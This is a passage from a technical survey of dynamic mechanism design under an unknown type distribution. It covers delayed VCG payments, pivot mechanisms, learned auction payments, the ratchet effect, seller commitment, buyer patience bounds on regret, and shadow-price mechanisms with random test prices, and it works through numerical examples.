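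In the other family, types follow a gamma distribution with an unknown rate, and the prior for the rate is also a gamma distribution. The exponential distribution is a special case. The forecast for the next agent is a weighted average of the prior mean and the type just observed, and the weight on the observed type is the slope, which is below one. With one object and two agents, agent 1's type exceeds this forecast exactly when it exceeds the prior mean. So the designer can post the prior mean as the price and loses nothing by ignoring the information about F in the report.

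The condition usually fails when the designer's beliefs fall into separate clusters, such as a strong market and a weak one, so that a single report can move her from one to the other. It is hardest to satisfy for the first few agents. If the two-period example were extended to more agents and objects, the first report would settle which distribution is correct, so the cutoffs would be fixed from the second agent on.

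The results depend on each type being a single number. Gershkov and Moldovanu conclude that if agents can differ in several ways, for instance because they rank the objects differently, efficiency is impossible under learning with immediate payments for almost every choice of the model's parameters.

### Why a one-shot auction does not have this problem

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments charge each agent the loss that her presence causes the others. With one object, this is the second-price auction, because without the winner, the bidder with the second-highest report would have got the object. When all the agents report at once, the designer can calculate the loss from the other agents' reports and does not need F.

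With two periods, agent 2 has not reported when agent 1 pays, so the designer must replace the missing report with a forecast. If she knows F, the forecast is a constant, and David Parkes and Satinder Singh showed in 2003 that VCG payments extend to this case. If she does not know F, the forecast depends on agent 1's report. Suppose she charged agent 1 the forecast anyway, which is 0.5 after a winning report below 1 and 1.5 after a winning report above 1. An agent with value 1.6 would report 0.9 and keep a surplus of 1.1 instead of 0.1.

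Economists already knew of a similar problem in auctions where one bidder's information affects what the object is worth to another, as when one bidder for an oil field has a geologist's report. Eric Maskin showed in 1992 that such auctions can fail to be efficient. Here each agent cares only about her own type, and the dependence on others' information comes entirely from the designer's learning. A rule that did not use the forecast would remove this dependence, but the efficient rule has to use it.

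### Delaying payments until the later reports are in

The remedy is to delay agent 1's payment until agent 2 has reported. Suppose the designer promises agent 1 a transfer equal to whatever value agent 2 gets from the object, according to agent 2's report r₂. Agent 1's payoff is then total welfare, so she wants the designer to make the efficient choice, which requires an honest report from her. These transfers would be expensive, so the designer also subtracts r₂ whether or not agent 1 gets the object. Agent 1 cannot influence r₂, so her incentives stay the same. She therefore pays r₂ if she gets the object and nothing otherwise. Agent 2 gets the object for free if it is still available.

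If agent 1 has value 1.1, she can infer that F is uniform on [1,2] and that r₂ will be 1.5 on average. Claiming 0.9 to win the object would therefore lose her 0.4 on average. If her value is 0.9 or 1.6, she wins by reporting honestly, with an expected gain of 0.4 or 0.1 respectively. Welfare reaches the first-best level of 1.125. Gershkov and Moldovanu prove that, in their general model too, a truthful mechanism can always carry out the efficient rule if payments can wait until the last agent has arrived. Delaying payments has no benefit when F is known.

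Truthful reporting is now optimal only on average. The agent with value 1.6 pays more than the object is worth to her whenever r₂ exceeds 1.6, which happens 40 per cent of the time.

Agent 1 must also have the same beliefs about agent 2 as the designer. In the Pareto example with α = 2 and R = 1, suppose agent 1 knows that W is 1.2, so she expects agent 2 to report 0.6. If she reported her value of 0.7 truthfully, the designer would keep the object for agent 2. She therefore reports 0.8, wins, and expects to gain 0.1. This lie raises expected welfare, because agent 1 knows more than the designer, but with more arrivals it would also distort the designer's estimate of F. The immediate price of 0.75 has neither weakness, since any agent with a higher value does best to accept it, whatever she believes. A designer whose beliefs meet the interval condition therefore has good reason to prefer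 immediate payments.

Gershkov and Moldovanu raise practical objections to delayed payments. If arrivals are far apart, the early agents may no longer exist when the later ones report. It is also hard to write a contract that covers the distant future and to collect money for something that happened long ago.

A further difficulty is that the last agent's report affects only what agent 1 pays. Agent 2 is therefore indifferent between the truth and any lie, and the equilibrium assumes that agent 2 tells the truth. This indifference also makes collusion easier. An agent 1 with value 1.6 who has won the object expects to pay 1.5, and agent 2 can reduce that to zero by reporting 0, without losing anything. The two can then share the saving. Collusion is harder in an ordinary auction, where bidders must agree on who gets the object as well as how to divide the money, without knowing each other's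 values.

### Team payments and the dynamic pivot mechanism

If agents stay in the mechanism and their types change over time, the mechanism no longer has to settle payments with agents who have left. The two main mechanisms in this literature come from *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) and *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010).

Athey and Segal start from the transfer just described. In every period, each agent receives the sum of the other agents' payoffs, so everyone wants total welfare to be high and reports honestly. The drawback is that with n agents, the designer pays out n − 1 times the total welfare.

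To balance the budget, the designer pays each agent only for the new information she reports. When agent j reports a new type, the designer recalculates the present value of the other agents' expected payoffs and pays agent j the change, which the others fund. Nobody can predict how a correct forecast will change, so the others' expected payment to agent j is zero, whatever they have reported. These payments therefore don't change the others' incentives.

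This step requires that an agent's private information not help her predict the other agents' future reports, and Athey and Segal assume independent types for the balanced version. This assumption fails when F is unknown. An agent who has been underreporting has made the designer too pessimistic about F, and she knows that the other agents' honest reports will push the forecast back up. She can therefore predict and influence the payments that she will have to help finance. The unbalanced version still works without independence if everyone shares the same prior over F, and the delayed payment in the two-period example is a special case of it.

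Bergemann and Välimäki generalise the second-price idea instead. In each period, agent i pays for the harm that her presence does to the others in that period and in the future:

payment = (the others' payoffs this period if the choice ignored her, minus their payoffs under the actual choice) + γ × (what the others could expect from next period on, without her, after the choice that ignored her, minus the same after the actual choice).

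A scheduling problem shows how the two parts combine. Three agents each have one task for a machine that can do one task per period. The tasks are worth 10, 6 and 2, and the discount factor is 0.9. In a one-shot auction for the machine, the agent with the task worth 10 would pay 6. Here, she only delays the others by one period, so she pays the value they lose. The task worth 6 moves from the first period to the second and loses 10 per cent of its value, which is 0.6. The task worth 2 moves from the second period to the third and loses (0.9 − 0.81) × 2 = 0.18, so she pays 0.78 in total.

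Under the pivot payments, truthful reporting is best for each agent after every history and whatever the others' current types are, provided the others are truthful. This is stronger than BIC but weaker than the Nash condition, because an agent may still regret an honest report after learning something in a later period. Agents are always willing to stay, and the designer has to commit only to the payments for the current period. She never loses money, but the payments leave her with a surplus. Pavan contrasts them with the balanced team payments, which add up to zero in every period but may not keep agents in the mechanism.

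Bergemann and Välimäki assume that everyone knows the payoff functions, the distribution of initial types and the probabilities with which types change, and that types are independent across agents. The future part of the pivot payment is a forecast that uses all of this. For agent 1 in the two-period example, the forecast would be 0.5 or 1.5 depending on her own report. This is the price that gave the agent with value 1.6 an incentive to lie.

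They also show that, if preferences are diverse enough, the pivot mechanism is the only efficient mechanism with these incentive and participation properties that also stops charging or paying agents once they no longer affect any decision. Delayed payments violate that last condition because agent 1 pays after all the decisions that concern her have been made.

### Learning the payments while the market runs

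A seller who doesn't know how the market behaves can try to estimate VCG payments from the reports. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) does this for a market that never restarts. Earlier work on learned VCG payments assumed that the market returned to its starting point after every round or block of rounds. In the paper's model, the seller's allocation affects the market's next state. Each bidder has a fixed average value for every combination of state and allocation, but neither she nor the seller knows it in advance. After receiving an allocation, she learns what it was worth to her and reports that number.

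The seller works in episodes that get longer over time and keeps the allocation rule and payments fixed within each one. Each episode begins with a short phase in which nobody pays while the market settles under the new rule, followed by a longer phase in which the seller charges the bidders. At the end of the episode, she re-estimates how the market moves and what the bidders' values are. She then solves n + 1 optimisation problems, one to find the best rule with everybody present and one for each bidder to find how well the others could do without that bidder.

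The seller never uses the rules that leave one bidder out, but she needs to know how they would perform to set the payments. She therefore tries every allocation in every state with some minimum frequency δ. She also uses a high estimate of what the others could earn without a bidder and a low estimate of what they earn with that bidder present, so she tends to overcharge slightly. Reversing these errors favours the bidders.

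Under the truthfulness guarantee, a bidder's average gain per round from lying tends to zero or less as the number of rounds grows. The proof bounds the total gain over T rounds at the order of T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this allows a gain of about 0.01 per round, or 10,000 in total. Yin and colleagues' bound for allocation without payments grows only like √T. Leon and Etesami also assume that every other bidder's strategy depends only on the current state and allocation. Honest bidders meet this assumption, so the guarantee covers the case that BIC requires, but it doesn't cover markets where rivals react to one another's past bids.

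Their regret bound for welfare contains a term εT, the loss from trying bad allocations, and a term proportional to δ^(−1/3) T^(2/3). They obtain regret on the order of T^(2/3) by letting ε shrink like T^(−1/3). But a smaller ε requires a smaller δ, which makes the second term larger. If δ has to shrink in proportion to ε, the lowest regret the bound gives is on the order of T^(3/4), or about 32,000 instead of 10,000 over a million rounds. Anyone applying the result should therefore work out δ for their market before relying on the T^(2/3) rate.

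### An unknown F makes types correlated

An agent who does not know F can treat her own type as evidence about the others', as the bidders with a shared prior did in the previous section. From her point of view the types are correlated, even though each is an independent draw from F. This kind of correlation caused the problem with immediate payments, but a designer can also exploit it by making payments depend on other agents' reports, as Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in papers of 1985 and 1988.

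Suppose a seller has a copy of an item for each of two buyers, whose values are either 1/2 or 1. Demand is equally likely to be weak or strong, and nobody knows which it is. Each buyer has value 1 with probability 1/3 if demand is weak and 2/3 if it is strong. A buyer with value 1 therefore thinks that demand is probably strong, and that the other buyer has value 1 with probability 5/9. A buyer with value 1/2 thinks this probability is 4/9.

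The seller gives both buyers a copy. Each buyer pays 3 if the other reports a value of 1, and receives 1.5 if the other reports 1/2. A buyer with value 1 expects to pay (5/9) × 3 − (4/9) × 1.5 = 1, and a buyer with value 1/2 expects to pay (4/9) × 3 − (5/9) × 1.5 = 1/2. Each expects to pay exactly what the item is worth to her, so the seller takes the whole surplus. No buyer can gain by lying, because her report affects only the other buyer's payment.

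In theory, then, not knowing F could be an advantage to the seller, as long as the buyers don't know it either. But the payments are large and grow as the correlation weakens. If the two probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55 instead of 1/3 and 2/3, each buyer must pay 25.75 after one report and receive 24.25 after the other, for an item worth at most 1. The scheme also relies on the buyers' exact beliefs. A buyer who knows that demand is weak expects to pay nothing on average, and one who knows that it is strong expects to pay 1.5 and stays away.

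Gershkov and Moldovanu's delayed payments also let one agent's payment depend on another's report, but for efficiency instead of revenue. Other mechanisms use the other agents' reports to set an agent's price without charging her these extreme amounts. The section on using other agents' reports covers them.

### What agents learn from the designer's rules

Buyers may know little about F at first, but those who keep using a mechanism can learn what the designer knows. Doval and Smolin (2026), in *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, study a designer who knows a fixed state of the world, such as the strength of demand, and repeatedly uses the same mechanism with agents who observe their own allocations and payments.

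Their opening example has the same values and probabilities as the one above, but with a single buyer and a seller who knows whether demand is weak or strong. The buyer always gets the item, and pays nothing if demand is weak and 3/2 if it is strong. Before seeing an outcome, a buyer with value 1 thinks that demand is strong with probability 2/3 and expects to pay 1, and a buyer with value 1/2 expects to pay 1/2. Used once, the mechanism earns the seller 3/4 on average, which is the whole surplus. If the seller uses it again, the buyer already knows from her first payment whether demand is weak or strong. She keeps returning if the item is free, and never returns if the price is 3/2.

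Doval and Smolin call a mechanism calibrated if it is still incentive compatible, and agents are still willing to take part, once the agents know everything that repeated use would teach them. They prove that when each agent's payoff depends only on her own type and allocation, the designer of a calibrated mechanism can do no better than if everybody knew the state and the designer used the best mechanism for it. In the example, the seller charges 1/2 when demand is weak and 1 when it is strong. She earns 1/2 in the first case and 2/3 in the second, an average of about 0.58 instead of 0.75.

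Hiding the state can help the designer only by making it easier to keep agents honest or willing to take part. If the state does not affect an agent's payoff directly, it matters to her only through the rule she faces, and she learns that rule by using it. So the designer gains nothing by using one mechanism for both states to hide which one holds. A designer who has to learn F from reports cannot do better than one who knew it from the start, so the same upper bound applies to her when agents have this much time to learn.

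The conclusion changes if the state affects what the item is worth. In another example from the same paper, a seller has an item of version L or R, each equally likely, and faces one of three equally likely kinds of buyer. One kind prefers L, another prefers R, and the third values both equally. If the seller always reveals the version, the best price is 2 and she earns 4/3 on average. She can raise this to about 1.58 by revealing L only some of the time and otherwise leaving the buyer to believe that R has probability 2/3. At that belief the three kinds of buyer value the item at 5/3, 2 and 5/3, so she can sell to all of them at 5/3. This exception matters less when the unknown is F itself, because the distribution of other people's types does not change how much an agent values an item.

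Doval and Smolin justify the calibration requirement by modelling a single, infinitely patient agent who plays the same mechanism forever. They prove that the long-run outcomes are exactly those a designer can achieve by first disclosing some information about the state and then committing to a rule that does not depend on the state.

They then let the designer change the rule with the agent's history. This does not help her hide the state, but it lets her check whether the frequency of each report matches the distribution of types. Suppose the agent is equally likely to have a low or a high value each round, there are no payments, and the designer wants to give the agent an item only when the agent's value is high. In a single round, the agent would always claim a high value. Over many rounds, the designer can require half the reports to be high, so each time the agent falsely reports a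 high value, she must also report a low value in a round when her value is high. If the designer can use payments, such checks do not expand the set of allocations she can achieve, though they may change the payments.

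## When agents return: how their patience limits any guarantee

A lie can benefit an agent who takes part in many rounds either immediately, as it did for the bidder who overreported under the half-price rule, or by getting her a better rule later, as it did for the buyer who halved her reports.

A better estimate of F shrinks the immediate gain from misreporting but not the gain from changing later rules, which faster learning can even increase. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) describe a buyer who always values the item at v but accepts only very low prices. A pricing algorithm that quickly learns which prices sell will soon offer her only those prices. If she had been honest, she would have paid almost v in nearly every round.

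### The ratchet effect

Economists studied this second kind of gain in planned economies. A firm that produces a lot shows the planner that it can, and the planner responds with tougher terms. The firm therefore holds back, which is called the ratchet effect. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985) analysed it in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, using a two-period model in which the planner cannot commit in advance to how she will revise the terms.

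In one version of their model, producing y units costs the firm y²/(2θ). The firm's productivity θ is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. The planner pays a bonus b per unit and adds or subtracts a lump sum. A firm that considers only the current period produces bθ. Suppose each unit is worth 2 to society, and each dollar paid to the firm costs society another dollar to raise. With a single period, the planner's best bonus is 6/7. She sets the lump sum so that a firm with θ = 1 breaks even, which leaves a firm with θ = 2 a profit of 0.37.

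With two periods and the same bonus in the first, a firm with θ = 2 would like to produce 12/7, but that would reveal its productivity, and the planner would then take all its profit in the second period. If it produces 6/7 instead, as a firm with θ = 1 would, it gives up 0.18 in the first period. It then earns 0.37 in the second period if the planner has learned nothing, and 0.5 if she takes the low output as proof that θ = 1. The firm therefore always produces 6/7 if its discount factor is above 0.5, always produces 12/7 if the factor is below about 0.37, and randomises between the two if the factor is in between.

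Hiding costs the firm b²/4, where b is the first-period bonus, so the planner can discourage hiding by raising b. Freixas and colleagues show that when hiding costs more as the bonus rises, the best first-period bonus is at least as high as the one-period optimum.

Full revelation is possible here only because the two productivity levels are far apart. Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, found that no first-period scheme leads every type to reveal itself when ability varies continuously. An agent who imitates a slightly less able one loses less now than they gain in the next period, like the bidder who shaded her report to lower future reserve prices.

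### What the designer's commitment changes

*Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) studies a seller who deals repeatedly with one buyer whose value never changes. If the seller cannot commit to future prices, a buyer who accepts a price reveals that her value is at least that high, and the seller can charge more from then on. The buyer therefore refuses all but the lowest prices until the game is nearly over.

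*Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014) calculates how much commitment is worth to a seller. The buyer has one value for all n rounds, drawn from a distribution the seller knows, uniform on [0,1]. A seller who commits to a price of 1/2 throughout earns n/4. A seller who can promise only that the price will not rise after a purchase earns about √(n/2), and one who can promise nothing earns an amount that does not grow with n. Over 200 rounds, full commitment earns 50 and the partial promise about 10.

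David Baron and David Besanko showed in 1984 that commitment never hurts the designer. Suppose that over n rounds, a seller without commitment could earn more than n times the best one-round revenue. She could then simulate the n-round game in a single round, pick one of its rounds at random and carry out that sale. On average, this would earn more than the best one-round revenue, which is impossible. A seller who knows the type distribution F should therefore commit to ignoring everything the buyer reveals.

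*Dynamic Pricing Experiment* tested these predictions in the laboratory on 1,410 buyer-seller relationships of up to ten periods, some with seller commitment and some without. The theory correctly predicted the general pattern of average prices.

A lack of commitment also undermines the revelation principle. If agents report their types honestly, the designer will use that information against them in the next round, so they have a reason to lie. In *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, Doval and Skreta (2021) give a replacement for the principle when the designer can commit within a round but not beyond it. The agent reports her type privately to the mechanism, and the designer sees only an allocation and updated probabilities for her type. Doval and Skreta prove that mechanisms of this form can produce every equilibrium outcome with honest reports and correct probabilities.

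Suppose 60 per cent of buyers value an item at 1 and the rest at 1/2. A seller who learns nothing in round 1 will charge 1 in round 2, which earns 0.6 a buyer, compared with 0.5 from charging 1/2. If the mechanism identifies half of the buyers who report 1 and reveals nothing about anyone else, only 3/7 of the remaining buyers have value 1, so the seller earns more by charging them 1/2. The designer therefore has to satisfy the usual conditions on the agents' behaviour and also make sure that, given what she learns, she will want to use the rule she is expected to use next. She must also be unable to look at the private reports, so a platform would need a trusted intermediary or something equivalent.

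Commitment alone does not help a designer who does not know F, because she cannot promise to use the best rule for F without knowing which rule that is. An agent whose type is redrawn every round reveals nothing about her next type, but she reveals something about F, which stays the same. She therefore benefits from hiding F for the same reason that an agent with a fixed value benefits from hiding that value.

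### Measuring patience

How much an agent would sacrifice now for better rules later depends on her patience, H. Huh and Kandasamy define it for any weights w₁, w₂, …, w_T that an agent puts on the rounds, as long as the weights never increase:

H = max over t of min[(wₜ + wₜ₊₁ + … + w_T)/wₜ, number of rounds the agent takes part in].

The sum in brackets is the total weight of all rounds from t onwards, as a multiple of round t's weight. With several agents, H is the largest value among them. If wₜ = γᵗ⁻¹ and T is large, the sum is about 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor of 0.9 gives H = 10 and 0.99 gives H = 100. An agent who appears 50 times and does not discount has H = 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, her H is still 50, although 50 consecutive rounds are worth only 39.5 times the first round to her. With a factor of 0.9, her H is 10.

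Amin and colleagues use the sum of the weights from round 1, which equals H when the discount factor is constant but can be very different otherwise. A buyer who puts weight 1 on the first round and 0.01 on each of 9,999 later rounds has a total weight of about 101. From round 2 onwards, though, she cares equally about every remaining round, so H is 9,999.

Patience also depends on how often the rounds take place. An advertiser who discounts money by 10 per cent a year and enters a million auctions a day has a patience of about 3.5 billion rounds, or nine and a half years of auctions. Over a single year, H is about 0.95T. Holding the auctions twice as often would double both H and T, so the seller would collect more data but the buyer would be just as patient relative to the horizon.

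Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers are much less patient than sellers. Someone who has just looked at a product online is valuable to its maker for only a short time, and an advertisement for a film is nearly worthless long after the release. The argument is plausible for a single campaign, but less so for an intermediary that buys for many advertisers year after year.

### Why one patient buyer forces high regret

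A seller posts a price in each of T rounds to one buyer who cares equally about all of them. The buyer's value is either 1/2 in every round or 1 in every round, and the seller does not know which. She commits in advance to how each price will depend on earlier reports. If the buyer reported honestly, the seller would learn F from one report.

Suppose truthful reporting is optimal for both kinds of buyer, and let R(1/2) and R(1) be the seller's expected total revenue from each.

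A buyer with value 1/2 never pays more than 1/2 for a copy, so she must buy at least 2R(1/2) copies on average. A buyer with value 1 can report 1/2 in every round. She then faces the same prices and buys the same copies, each worth 1 to her, so her payoff is at least 2R(1/2) − R(1/2) = R(1/2). If she reports honestly, she gets at most T copies and pays R(1), for a payoff of at most T − R(1). Honesty is optimal only if

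T − R(1) ≥ R(1/2), or R(1/2) + R(1) ≤ T.

A seller who knew the value would earn T/2 from one buyer and T from the other, or 3T/2 in total. The two regrets therefore add up to at least T/2, so one of them must be at least T/4, which is 2,500 over 10,000 rounds. A mechanism that earns nearly 5,000 from the buyer with value 1/2 can earn at most about 5,000 from the buyer with value 1, half of what she would pay if the seller knew her value.

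The seller can achieve a regret of T/4 without using the reports. If she tosses a fair coin each round to choose between prices of 1/2 and 1, she earns T/4 in expectation from the buyer with value 1/2 and 3T/4 from the buyer with value 1, a regret of T/4 in both cases. So learning does not improve the worst-case regret against a fully patient buyer.

Accepting approximate honesty makes little difference. If the buyer with value 1 can gain up to ε in total by lying, the condition becomes R(1/2) + R(1) ≤ T + ε, and one of the regrets is still at least T/4 − ε/2. With T = 10,000 and ε = 100, this lower bound is 2,450.

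Huh and Kandasamy prove the general form of this result, that regret is at least H/4 for some sequence of types. If the buyer discounts, the same comparison holds with each round multiplied by her discount weight, so the sum of the weights replaces T. The seller does not discount, and the seller's shortfall is never negative in any round, so the seller's actual regret is at least the weighted regret. To get H instead of the sum of the weights from round 1, they set the buyer's value to 0 until the round from which she is most patient.

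Over the whole horizon, the bound is 2.5 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 25 with a discount factor of 0.99. For a buyer who takes part 50 times and does not discount, it is 12.5. These bounds are all small over 10,000 rounds, but for the buyer who put weight 0.01 on every round after the first, the bound is about 2,500.

Huh and Kandasamy's result applies to mechanisms in which honesty is optimal, but Amin and colleagues had already shown that a designer cannot do better by letting the buyer lie and allowing for it. In their model, the buyer chooses her best strategy, and the seller's regret is measured against what an honest buyer would have paid at the best fixed price. They prove that every pricing algorithm has regret of at least a twelfth of the sum of the buyer's weights for some F. The comparison between values 1/2 and 1 still works if the buyer lies, because a buyer with value 1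 can copy a buyer with value 1/2, and it improves the constant from a twelfth to a quarter.

A buyer who lies might pay more than her value now to get better prices later. Amin and colleagues therefore need an extra step in their proof, showing that an optimal buyer's total surplus is at least as large without discounting as with it.

These are worst-case results. A seller who happens to post 1/2 when values are uniform on [0,1] has no regret, however patient the buyer is.

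### What a seller can achieve with impatient buyers

When the buyer's value is fixed, Amin and colleagues start the price at 1 and lower it by about 1/√T of its current level each time the buyer refuses. If she accepts, the price stays the same. She will refuse a price below her value only if the later savings are worth more to her than buying now. A buyer with patience H can gain at most about H/√T of the price by refusing once more.

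The regret is at most on the order of H√T. For a buyer with value 0.8 and 10,000 rounds, a more exact version of the bound is about 820 if the discount factor is 0.9, which is about a tenth of the 8,000 that a fully informed seller would earn. If the factor is 0.99, the bound is about 4,060, or roughly half.

Later work improved greatly on this algorithm. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) studies a broad family of similar algorithms, whose prices only fall, and shows that none can bring regret below the order of √T. It also gives an algorithm that makes buyers lose more by refusing a price below their value, with regret within a factor of about log T of the lower bound for all algorithms. According to *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019), the best possible regret for any fixed discount factor below 1 grows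 only like log log T, which is about 2.2 for 10,000 rounds. At a discount factor of 1, it is proportional to T.

These results do not carry over directly to a buyer whose value is a new draw from F each round, since the seller then has to learn a whole distribution. For this case, Amin and colleagues divide the horizon into phases, each twice as long as the last. In each phase, the seller first tries each price on a finite list for a set number of rounds, then charges the one that earned the most for the rest of the phase. The buyer has no reason to lie in these later rounds, because the seller ignores them when she sets future prices. To change the chosen price, the buyer has to lie during the trials, and longer trials increase the surplus lost by doing so.

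If a phase of length L contains about L^α trials of each price, regret is on the order of

T^α + H^(1/α),

ignoring logarithms and constants. The first term is the cost of trying bad prices. The second comes from the early phases, whose trials are too short to deter a buyer with patience H. If H = T^c, the best choice is α = √c, which gives regret on the order of T^√c. Over 10,000 rounds, this is about 100 for H = 10 and about 670 for H = 100, compared with lower bounds of 2.5 and 25. The constants depend on F and become large if two prices earn nearly the same. The theorem also assumes that F has no sudden jumps. Otherwise two almost identical prices could earn the seller very different amounts, and it would cost the buyer almost nothing to mislead her about which was better.

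Huh and Kandasamy's mechanism adds a penalty for lying and has regret on the order of √(HT), even if types are not drawn from a distribution. All these bounds become useless when H is proportional to T, as the lower bound requires.

### What the lower bound leaves possible

Huh and Kandasamy's proposition covers posted prices and lotteries over them, so it does not formally rule out other rules, such as entry fees or payments that depend on the whole history. But the comparison between the two buyers needs only three conditions. The buyer with value 1/2 must not lose by taking part, the buyer with value 1 must be able to imitate her, and nobody can get more than T copies. A more complicated payment rule for the same single buyer therefore helps only if it breaks one of these conditions, for example because participation is compulsory.

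The result also concerns revenue. A designer who wants only to maximise welfare can give a single buyer a free copy every round, or run a second-price auction with several buyers, without knowing F. Patience matters for welfare when the designer has to learn in order to choose the allocation, or cannot use payments.

The seller in the lower bound sees only reports, so she cannot tell a buyer with value 1/2 from a buyer with value 1 who imitates that type. If she can sometimes verify the true value and punish a false report, for example by refusing to sell for a while, then the buyer risks a loss by imitating, and the inequality that imitation imposes between R(1/2) and R(1) no longer has to hold.

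Having several agents can help the designer even without verification. If all of them draw their types from the same F, the designer can set each agent's price from the others' reports, so that no agent's report changes her own price. This doesn't work if each agent has her own distribution, because the others' reports then provide no information about her. Competition can also help a seller who cannot commit. Devanur and colleagues describe later work on a seller who knows F and offers one copy a day to several buyers at a common price. The seller can earn a constant fraction of what full commitment would bring, because a common price limits how far one buyer's past purchases can be used against that buyer.

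## With payments: updating the rule rarely and testing reports at random

An agent who can influence later rules lies when the later gain outweighs the immediate loss. A designer who can charge payments can delay the gain by changing the rule only occasionally, and can make every lie carry an expected loss by sometimes offering an agent the item at a random price. Dai and colleagues do both in their mechanism for allocation under long-term constraints.

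### Shadow prices

Suppose a planner runs a computing cluster and lets one agent use it in each round. Agent i values the slot at vᵢ, between 0 and 1, which only she knows. Her job would use cᵢ units of electricity, which the planner can observe. Each agent's value and electricity use are drawn anew every round from her own type distribution, which the planner does not know. Over T rounds the cluster may use at most ρT units, where ρ is the allowance per round. The planner wants to maximize the total value of the accepted jobs.

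With honest agents, she can put a price λ on each unit of electricity and give the slot to the agent with the highest adjusted value, vᵢ − λcᵢ, or to nobody if all are negative. This shadow price is an estimate of what a unit of the budget would be worth in other rounds. If λ is too low, the budget runs out early, and if it is too high, some of it goes unused. The usual method starts from a guess and adjusts λ after every round, raising it if the job used more than ρ and lowering it if the job used less. Its regret, measured against somebody who knew all the values in advance, grows like √T, and no method that has to learn the distributions can improve on that rate.

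Dai and colleagues allow many constraints, each with its own shadow price. Their printed algorithm always picks an agent, but their proofs let the planner leave the slot empty, and she needs this option. If every job used one unit and the allowance were 0.35 units per round, a planner who could not refuse jobs would use up the whole budget in the first 35 per cent of rounds, whatever the shadow price.

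### Charging the winner

The planner cannot observe values, so she computes each agent's adjusted report, rᵢ − λcᵢ, and gives the slot to the agent with the highest one. The winner pays the second-highest adjusted report plus the cost of her electricity at the shadow price.

Suppose λ is 0.5. Agent 1 reports 0.8 and needs 0.6 units, so her adjusted report is 0.5. Agent 2 reports 0.7 and needs 0.2 units, so her adjusted report is 0.6. Agent 2 wins and pays 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Any report above 0.6 would have won, so she pays the threshold for winning, as in a second-price auction. Truthful reporting is therefore a dominant strategy in a single round, as long as the agents' reports in that round do not change λ.

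Reports do change later values of λ. Suppose the planner reserves a share of the slots for each side, so agent 1's jobs draw on one budget and everybody else's jobs draw on another. Both shadow prices are 0.2, every job uses one unit, and the highest rival report is 0.9. Agent 1 then pays 0.2 + (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.9 to win. If she underreports for a while, her rivals win more often and use up their budget faster, so their shadow price rises, say to 0.3. With her own shadow price still at 0.2, she would now pay 0.2 + (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.8. Her own shadow price also falls, because she has used less of her budget, which lowers her payment further.

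### Epochs

To delay this gain, the planner divides the T rounds into epochs and changes the shadow prices only between them. An agent who cared only about the current epoch would report honestly throughout it. If she also cares about later epochs, she can gain from a lie only once the next epoch begins, and she discounts that gain by a factor of γ for each round she waits.

Reports can still affect later rounds of the same epoch, but only because the planner refuses any job that would exceed a budget. The equilibrium in the proof therefore applies only up to the first round in which a budget could run out, and Dai and colleagues bound the number of remaining rounds separately.

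### Random test prices

Delaying updates is not enough to ensure truthful reports, because many lies don't reduce an agent's payoff in the current round. An agent whose adjusted value is far below the highest rival's loses whether she reports her true value or a somewhat lower one, so even a tiny future gain gives her a reason to lie.

The planner therefore makes each round in an epoch of ℓ rounds a test with probability 1/ℓ. In a test, the planner picks one agent at random and draws a price p uniformly from [0,1]. If the agent's report is at least p, she gets the slot and pays p. Otherwise, nobody gets it. Agents report before they learn whether the round is a test.

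Suppose the chosen agent has value v and reports v + d. The lie makes no difference if the price p is below v or above v + d. With probability d, the price falls in between and she buys at an average loss of d/2, so the lie costs her d²/2 on average. If she reports v − d instead, then with probability d she misses a purchase that would have earned her d/2 on average, so the cost is the same. This cost does not depend on her rivals' reports.

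Earlier research on repeated second-price auctions used random prices. Golrezaei, Javanmard and Mirrokni applied them in 2021 to contextual auctions, where a bidder's value depends on features of the item that the seller can observe, such as who will see an advertisement. Their bidders also discount the future. Their seller learns how the features determine values so that she can set prices, while the planner here learns how scarce each budget is.

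### The arithmetic of one lie

Each agent faces a test with probability 1/(nℓ) in each round, so a misreport of size d lowers her expected payoff by d²/(2nℓ). If τ rounds remain in the epoch and she can gain at most 1 in each round after it ends, her discounted future gain from the misreport is at most γ^τ/(1 − γ).

With five agents, epochs of 1,000 rounds and γ = 0.9, a misreport of 0.01 loses the agent 0.00005 in a test. The chance of a test is 1 in 5,000, so the expected loss is 10⁻⁸. With τ rounds left in the epoch, the future gain is at most 10 × 0.9^τ, which falls below that loss when τ reaches 197. Misreports larger than 0.01 therefore cannot benefit an agent until about the last 197 rounds of the epoch.

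Most of the protection comes from the delay. Testing 100 times as often would shorten the unprotected stretch by only 44 rounds but waste far more slots. The future gain from a lie shrinks exponentially with the delay, so the tests only have to make the loss from lying nonzero.

With γ = 0.99, the same argument protects no round. In the first round of the epoch, the future gain from lying could be as much as 0.004, while even the largest possible lie, a misreport of 1, loses the agent only 0.0001. Epochs of 10,000 rounds would protect all but about the last 2,500. In general, the unprotected stretch is roughly H × ln(2nℓH/d²) rounds, where H is the agent's patience. For the advertiser in the previous section, who enters a million auctions a day and discounts money by 10 per cent a year, each epoch would have to last more than 500 years.

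The limit of 1 on an agent's gain per round is also too low. Payments depend on shadow prices, which can be as high as 1/ρ, so a change in those prices can be worth more than 1 a round to an agent. In the full proof, the limit is 2(1 + 2S), where S is the sum of 1/ρ over all the constraints. With five constraints and an allowance of 0.25 for each, S is 20 and the limit is 82. This lengthens the unprotected stretch from 197 rounds to about 239.

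### The guarantee for the simpler mechanism

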